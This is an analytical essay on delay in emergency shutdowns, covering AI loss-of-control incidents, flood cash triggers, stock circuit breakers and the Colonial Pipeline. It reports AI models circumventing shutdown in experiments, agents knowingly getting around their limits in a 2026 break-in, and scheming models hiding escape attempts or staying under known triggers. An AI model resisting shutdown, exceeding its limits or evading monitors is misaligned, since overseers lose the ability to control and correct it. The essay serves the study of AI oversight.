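Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has argued that a developer might not withdraw a model even after seeing very strong evidence of misbehaviour. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* urges people to plan for developers that knowingly deploy scheming models, which secretly work against the people in charge of them. Shlegeris thinks a developer might do this even if it were unjustified, although it might then spend a much larger share of its resources on addressing the danger.

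A developer could reach that point without denying the facts. Suppose an escape attempt is 50 times as likely from a misbehaving system as from a sound one. Seeing one would then raise a 1% estimate that the system is misbehaving to 34%. That is well above the 10% threshold for a system that rivals could replace, but below the 60% threshold for one that nobody can do without. Staff who want to continue can also dispute the figure of 50 by saying that this was one transcript among millions, that the model was acting out a story, or that it stopped behaving this way after retraining. Any of these may be true, but the last is weak evidence that the system is sound, because a model that had learned to hide its attempts would look the same.

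The decision to shut down an AI model is harder when many copies of it are running. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Shlegeris compared AI systems with Google's employees, probably fewer than 1% of whom are spies. A company that catches one spy can keep the rest of its staff, but Shlegeris said that probably either all copies of an AI model are scheming or none are. Evidence against one copy is therefore evidence against every copy, and a developer that takes it seriously may have to stop them all at once.

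Redwood's researchers don't all assume that developers would keep using models they had caught misbehaving. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* describes a "catch-then-shut-down plan", in which a developer stops using models it has caught trying to escape, and considers it plausible that developers will adopt it. The essay anticipates the objection that this asks absurdly little of them. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* goes further, arguing that catching an AI changes the situation substantially because it makes serious misalignment clear, and that a shutdown until there are credible solutions then becomes "far more likely". A shutdown could become far more likely and still not be likely, so this argument is compatible with expecting developers to continue.

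OpenAI stopped all work with the models most involved in the Hugging Face break-in, which counts against the pessimistic view. But by then the break-in had harmed another company and the public knew about it. An attempt that staff caught internally, with no victim or publicity, would create much less pressure to stop.

Shlegeris also suggests strengthening the evidence by simulating a successful escape. Staff could vary the conditions, show the model what it would see if it had escaped, and watch what it did next. This could produce hundreds of transcripts rather than a single disputed one. It works only if the model can't distinguish the simulation from a real escape, and AISI had trouble meeting that condition with GPT-6 Astra.

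### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested how people with government experience might respond to a much larger AI emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials, including 7 at the most senior level, and 33 were analysts. Only the fourth group came entirely from government.

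The scenario opens with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators establish that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories, for no known reason.

In every run, the participants' advice depended on who they thought was responsible. They saw an attack by China as an act of war that called for military moves around Taiwan, but if a runaway AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. Because the United States could hardly do both, they wanted a faster way to attribute such attacks and looked for steps that would make sense whoever was behind them, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

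Participants in all four runs also doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown of the affected machines, and asked how to switch off only the most dangerous ones. They did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, and they would have needed the cooperation of the companies that made and ran the machines, some of which were abroad. Some participants thought the machines would need built-in physical shutdown switches in case the attackers controlled the software. Participants expected their emergency measures to have serious social and economic side effects but could not say how large these would be, so they lacked a good estimate of C in the cost-loss rule as well as of p.

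Participants said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would make them more likely to respond aggressively and take preventive steps, even disruptive ones.

The exercises did not measure delay and were poorly suited to reveal it. A facilitator asked for recommendations within two hours, nobody lost money or votes, and people had already died when the scenario began. Participants were unsure what had caused the harm, whereas staff who receive a first odd alert are unsure whether there will be any harm. The more useful finding may be that experienced people had no plan to follow. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), similarly found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

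### Reasons to expect easier decisions

Much of the difficulty disappears if developers can stop only part of a system. After the July incident, AISI paused its own highest-risk hacking tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. It did not have to close down, and none of these measures was permanent. By the start of October it could resume most of its testing, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

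Suppose that only a general shutdown, costing 100, would remove the whole danger, but cutting a system off from the internet would remove 70% of it at a cost of 10. The partial measure is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 1.4%, so a warning that implies a probability of 4.8% justifies it. After that, a general shutdown would cost another 90 and avert the remaining 300 in losses, which is worthwhile only if the probability is above 30%. A good partial measure therefore makes early action easier but weakens the case for a general shutdown.

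Shutting down an AI agent may also be technically easier than is often feared. Some writers commonly argue that capable agents will resist being switched off because almost any goal is easier to achieve if one keeps running. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that this argument needs much stronger assumptions before it applies to catastrophes. An agent may have several goals, including respecting what people want, and a catastrophe would set back many goals.

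Thorstad also reviews experiments on whether models resist shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Instructing the models to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. In a separate test, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three models by telling them how to comply. Thorstad points out that no model in Schlatter's study could do serious harm by continuing, and that most of the lasting resistance came from one of the 13.

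He objects to the quality of the arguments but does not show that shutdown would be easy. Models have also become much more capable since these experiments. The practical obstacle to shutting down today's systems may be finding everything that has to stop. In July 2026, OpenAI overlooked one running copy, though there was no sign that the model had resisted.

The opposite danger is overreaction. In the second half of RAND's scenario, participants' ideas for attacking the runaway agents included electromagnetic pulse weapons, and some thought civilians might be asked to destroy machines that could pose a risk. Others objected that this could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. Stix and colleagues warn that without an agreed definition, people may raise false alarms over events that fall well short of a loss of control. Acting on these would be expensive. An official who ordered the general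 shutdown after every 4.8% warning would spend about 2,080 for each loss of 1,000 averted.

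## Measures meant to shorten delay

A measure that makes people act sooner helps only if it saves time at the stage where the delay occurs and does not cause too many false alarms. A better alarm would have done little to speed up the venting at Fukushima, where most of the delay came after the order to vent.

### Paying for a flood before it arrives

A pre-set trigger is a condition that starts an emergency action without anyone having to decide again whether to act. It is meant to prevent decision inertia and blame avoidance. People choose the threshold before there is any warning, so when one comes they only have to check whether the forecast has crossed it.

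Aid agencies have begun to use triggers to send help before a disaster. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a pilot on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in July 2020. The United Nations had agreed the plan and set aside the money beforehand. The first of the plan's two triggers was a forecast, ten days ahead, of a more than 50% chance that the river would cross a level it reaches about once in five years. This trigger was met on 4 July, and the World Food Programme began telephoning poor households to check their details. The second was a five-day forecast that the water would rise to 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. It was met on 11 July and committed the agency to paying.

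More than half of the 23,434 households that received money got it on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak. Each received 4,500 taka, enough to buy food for about two weeks. In the severe flood of 2019, similar payments arrived 100 days after the peak.

Three months later, children in households that got the money were 5% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before, and adults reported 18.7% higher life satisfaction. In a second survey, recipients were 62% less likely to report having gone a whole day without food during the flood. They were also more likely to have moved relatives and livestock out of danger.

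The researchers could not assign the money at random, so they compared recipients with households on the same lists that missed out because they had no working account with bKash, the only mobile payment company the agency had hired. The two groups looked similar, but nobody had measured their incomes or wealth. The main comparison was also between cash and no cash, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from paying early. The findings on livestock and relatives are stronger evidence for paying early, because money that arrives after a flood cannot help anyone move animals to safety before it. Anticipation Hub's *Does cash assistance make a difference before floods?* describes another evaluation in Bangladesh with mixed results. Fewer recipients had to borrow (44%, against 56% of the comparison group), but more of them had been unable to work because of the flood.

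The trigger settled the decision to act, but it did not ensure that aid reached everyone it was meant for. The World Food Programme aimed to help 40,000 households and reached 38,000 by telephone, but about four in ten of the 40,000 got nothing, largely because the agency had contracted only one payment company. The trigger also relied on a single central gauge, which was crude because the flood peaked at very different times in different villages.

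Cash aid is unusually well suited to a pre-set trigger. If the river had stayed low, poor families would still have had money for food, so a false alarm would have wasted little and the agency could act on fairly weak evidence. An unnecessary evacuation has no such benefit, so officials are more likely to override an evacuation trigger, which is only advisory if they can do so. Lee County's officials appear to have overridden theirs before Hurricane Ian.

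### Trading halts in China and the United States

An automatic stop needs no human decision, which is useful if harm can spread faster than people can discuss it. American stock exchanges adopted such stops, known as circuit breakers, after share prices fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. Under the current rules, a computer checks the S&P 500 share index every second. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall brings another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

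The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. On 16 March the index crossed the limit one second after the market opened. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found that trading in all of the shares, more than 9,000, stopped on time. Staff at a separate exchange had to halt index futures by hand after hearing about the stop on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts.

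China introduced its own circuit breakers on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January the index reached the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. and the 7% limit at 1:33, a few minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached the two limits at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so investors had about a minute to trade between the two stops. Regulators suspended the system starting the next day.

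Many people blamed a magnet effect, in which investors who expect a halt may sell early to avoid getting stuck with their shares, pushing prices towards the limit. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues) tested this with second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. As the limit approached, prices were no more likely to fall than before and no more volatile in general, but sudden jumps became more likely. The study found no such link in a comparison period without circuit breakers. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) did find that volatility rises sharply near a halt, both in a mathematical model and in market data. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Kim, Suardi and Zhao) concluded that the halts delayed price adjustment and added to volatility.

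The halts probably hastened the selling, but they were not the only cause. BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, attributed part of that week's turmoil to the approaching end of a ban on share sales by major shareholders. According to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), the Chinese regulator denied that the circuit breaker was the main reason for the slump but admitted that it had done more harm than good. The evidence comes from only two days of halts.

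American exchanges reported no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March 2020 the index fell 6.07% without reaching the 7% limit. On each of the four days with a halt, it fell further after trading resumed but never reached 13%. However, the exchanges and trading firms were assessing their own system, and three of the four halts came within five minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush to sell. The academic study *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile just after reopening but the halts helped stabilise the market overall.

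The difference between the two countries may lie mostly in how they set their limits. China's limits were only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt a small further fall was enough to close the market. They were also low for such a volatile market. BOFIT notes that they would have stopped trading 20 times the previous summer.

American exchanges took decades to find settings they were happy with.

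| Rules adopted | Lowest trigger | Highest trigger | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points, then a fall of 12% | 400 points, then 19% | Prices never reached either |
| 1997 | 350 points, then 5.4% | 550 points, then 8.5% | Both halts took effect on 27 October 1997, and the market closed early after a fall of about 7% |
| 1998 | 10% | 30% | Trading continued on 6 May 2010 as prices fell about 9% and recovered within minutes |
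| 2012 | 7% | 20% | The lowest trigger stopped trading four times in March 2020 |

The early triggers for halting stock trading were set as fixed point drops, so they became more sensitive as share prices rose. By October 1997, a 350-point drop was a fall of only 4.54%, and the market had already fallen that much on 11 days since 1945. Exchanges could notice and correct this because large price falls are fairly common and easy to measure. A trigger for a dam breach or an AI system that escapes control might be just as badly set, and nobody would find out until the disaster.

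### Taking a small step first

Officials can act on weaker evidence if the first step is small and easy to undo, as the telephone calls in Bangladesh were. The World Food Programme took ten days to get from the first calls to the first payments. If it had waited until the second trigger on 11 July to start calling and then taken as long, the money would have arrived on 21 July, four days after the forecast peak. If the forecast had been wrong, the agency would have lost only the effort of making the calls.

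A small step can also make people feel they have dealt with a threat when they have not. OpenAI's repair of its shared software service in July 2026 may have had this effect, and agents were back on the internet a day after the tests resumed. Reversible steps work best if people agree in advance what they need to learn before reversing them.

The triggers for successive trading halts must also be far enough apart to leave time to think. In October 1997, American stock exchanges halted trading a second time only 24 minutes after resuming it. They later concluded that setting the two triggers so close together may have encouraged people to sell.

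### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

Delegated authority is meant to shorten the fourth stage of delay, authorisation. It lets a person who sees a danger stop the work without first having to reach an executive, which can be difficult outside working hours.

Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, gave everyone at the company the authority to stop work if they believed its systems were unsafe, according to *Testimony of Joseph Blount*, its chief executive's statement to Congress (Blount, 2021). Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note from hackers on an office computer. The control room supervisor ordered a shutdown because the hackers' software might spread, or might already have spread, to the computers that run the pipeline. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had stopped all 5,500 miles of pipeline by 6:10 (Blount,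 2021).

In an interview published by WGBH (2021), Blount said that the supervisor had decided "immediately". But according to his testimony, nearly an hour passed between the discovery of the note and the start of the shutdown, and he did not explain how staff spent it. Even so, this was fast for a decision that affected more than 50 million people. At Fukushima, approval and the public announcement alone took three hours.

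The shutdown did a lot of harm. Drivers began panic-buying, some places ran short of fuel, and the company could not begin returning all its lines to service until the evening of 12 May. It is hard to say whether the shutdown was worth it, because it may have prevented a much worse accident or none at all. Blount told Congress that it had stopped the attack from spreading, but he was defending his company, and he also said that staff did not know how far the attack had reached when they stopped the pipeline.

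The person nearest the danger often knows the most about it but has little knowledge of the wider consequences of stopping. A control room supervisor can judge whether a pipeline is safe, but can hardly estimate how many petrol stations in 13 states will run dry if it closes. Colonial's staff could close the pipeline in 15 minutes but needed more than five days to restore it. Letting the person nearest the danger decide to stop is therefore safest when the stop is brief or local.

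Employees' authority to stop an operation also has to be real in practice, and the board that investigated the Columbia accident found that at NASA it was not. Employees who expect to lose their jobs over a false alarm will keep asking for permission. Colonial's executives publicly supported their supervisor after an expensive shutdown, which probably encourages future shutdowns more than any written policy does.

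### Making a stop less costly

Colonial could have resumed deliveries sooner if it had been better able to run the pipeline by hand. It returned some local lines to manual operation within hours, but Blount told senators that many of the older workers who knew how to do this had been retiring, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*. Executives decided that paying the ransom and restarting the computers would be faster.

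Preparation of this kind lowers the cost of acting, and so lowers the action threshold. It can also save time directly. A county that improves its roads, for example, can wait longer for a better forecast before acting. American exchanges rehearse their trading halts several times a year. In March 2020, all shares in the main index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. They reopened fastest after the fourth, by which time traders had had some practice.

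In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) applies this argument to AI. He expects leaders to be readier to order a drastic shutdown if they know society can survive it. He therefore recommends making supplies of food, medicine and electricity more resilient, which would also help in other disasters.

Suppose a runaway AI system would cause a loss of 1,000, and shutting down the networks it uses would avert that loss at a cost of 300. The shutdown is worthwhile only if the probability of the loss is above 30%, so an official who puts it at 15% should not act. If backup systems let hospitals and banks work offline, and this reduced the cost of a shutdown to 100, the threshold would fall to 10%. The official should then act, and the average loss per warning would fall from 150 to 100. Backup systems costing 5 a year would pay for themselves if such a warning came at least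 once every ten years.

The argument is sound for officials who weigh the cost of stopping, but Gruetzemacher offers no direct evidence that leaders do this. The 2024 hurricane survey gives some reason to doubt it, since few of the emergency agencies said they considered what an evacuation would cost households. If officials don't weigh such costs, making a shutdown cheaper will limit the harm from their orders but may not lead them to act sooner. Preparation also competes for funding every year, and American voters have given politicians little credit for it.

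### Automatic breakers and authorised escalation for AI

Gruetzemacher divides serious losses of control over AI into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental loss, no system intends to escape control. For example, many AI agents might interact too fast for people to follow and exhaust a power supply or a market's cash. Cutting the links between the agents ends the problem, so he recommends automatic circuit breakers that reset quickly. In an adversarial loss, an AI system deliberately works against the people in charge and adapts to what they do. For this case he recommends escalating through increasingly severe steps, each authorised at a higher level. Officials would keep each step in place until they had verified that the danger was over, because a contained system might have hidden copies of itself that restart when restrictions end.

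He sorts the measures into three classes by how much they disrupt.

| Class | What it may involve | If the loss is accidental | If it is adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic kill switches and points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system |
| 1 | Restrictions on important infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators | Closing networks and denying the system computing power |
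| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdowns | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Cutting off power and production, despite catastrophic harm |

Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic stops in Class 2 because a false alarm could deprive billions of people of food, water or medical care. He wants extremely strong confirmation first, but admits that nobody may be able to get it quickly. In the most severe emergencies, decision-makers would therefore still have to decide whether to take highly disruptive action based on uncertain evidence.

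He suggests that each class of measures should become available when the incident's damage is roughly as great as the damage the measures would do. This works when the incident's damage is certain, but if a shutdown would do 100 units of damage and the danger is only 20% likely, the possible loss has to exceed 500 units to justify it.

It is harder to know which kind of incident is under way, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents knowingly got around their limits, but they were trying to finish test questions, and some of the danger came from how they shared what they had found. OpenAI responded roughly as one would to an accident, by cutting the connection, repairing it and restarting. Treating the incident as adversarial would have meant keeping the agents offline until OpenAI understood why they had done it.

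Automatic stops are also easier to avoid if those they are meant to control know the trigger. Chinese investors seem to have responded to a known limit by rushing to sell before the market reached it. A capable AI agent might instead stay just below the limit.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

In its August report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced changes that would affect several stages of delay. It was expanding its use of software that reads its models' reasoning and actions, and aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and the people who respond may end the experiment. If they can't prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

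Under this rule, staff now need a firm reason to let a test continue, which reverses the burden of proof that applied on 27 June. The rule also sets a deadline, and having one seemed to help agencies in the simulated plane crash.

The rule could have made a large difference on 19 July, when agents began reading passwords and other secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert. Even if OpenAI had taken the full 30 minutes to notify staff and they had taken another 30 to investigate, they would have paused the test within an hour. But responders that day also had to work out that the alert was connected to the test, and they could not pause "the relevant activity" until they knew which activity that was. OpenAI was therefore developing tools to find and stop tests by the type of work, agent or task.

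Other changes were still plans in August. OpenAI was writing a list of triggers by severity, covering attempts to get around limits, unauthorised coordination between agents and attacks on other companies' security. It planned to specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system, tell outsiders or approve a restart. It was also working on a way to end tests automatically if the people paged did not respond within a short time. This would matter most at night and on weekends, when several of that summer's alerts arrived.

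Pausing by default will cause many unnecessary pauses, but the loss from each should be fairly small. In the earlier example, where a pause meant a loss of 2 and could avert a loss of 1,000, pausing is worthwhile if at least one pause in 500 is necessary. The greater risk is that staff will tire of interruptions and dismiss alerts to keep their experiments running. OpenAI could check for this by having people outside the research teams review a sample of dismissed alerts.

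### Legal power to stop a model

A company can stop its own tests, but it can't stop a rival's model or close a national network. Gruetzemacher proposes that regulators be able to order emergency shutdowns of AI systems across industries, and that countries agree beforehand on how to act together. He expects automatic breakers to meet little political resistance because power grids and stock exchanges already use them. Preparing for escalation would be politically harder, since it would require an authorisation system at the level of national security. As more modest first steps, Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers set clear escalation procedures and practise them, and that governments consider requiring developers to report incidents.

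The US government already has some power to stop a model, as it showed by using export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The problem in that case was disputed evidence, not slow authorisation.

A power to act quickly on weak evidence is also easy to misuse. Officials could punish a company that had criticised them or help a competitor, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from honest caution if the evidence was secret. Even honest officials may stop too much, because other people bear the losses when services are interrupted. Gruetzemacher raises a related concern, that a recovery from an emergency would be inadequate if it concentrated power.

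One safeguard would let officials order a stop at once but have it lapse after a few days unless they give their evidence to a court or an independent panel. This would keep most of the speed and limit the harm from a false alarm. With a three-day limit in June 2026, Anthropic's customers would have regained the models after three days instead of 18, unless the government had persuaded the panel. But a fixed limit is itself a rigid trigger, and a dangerous model could return to use if investigators needed a fourth day.
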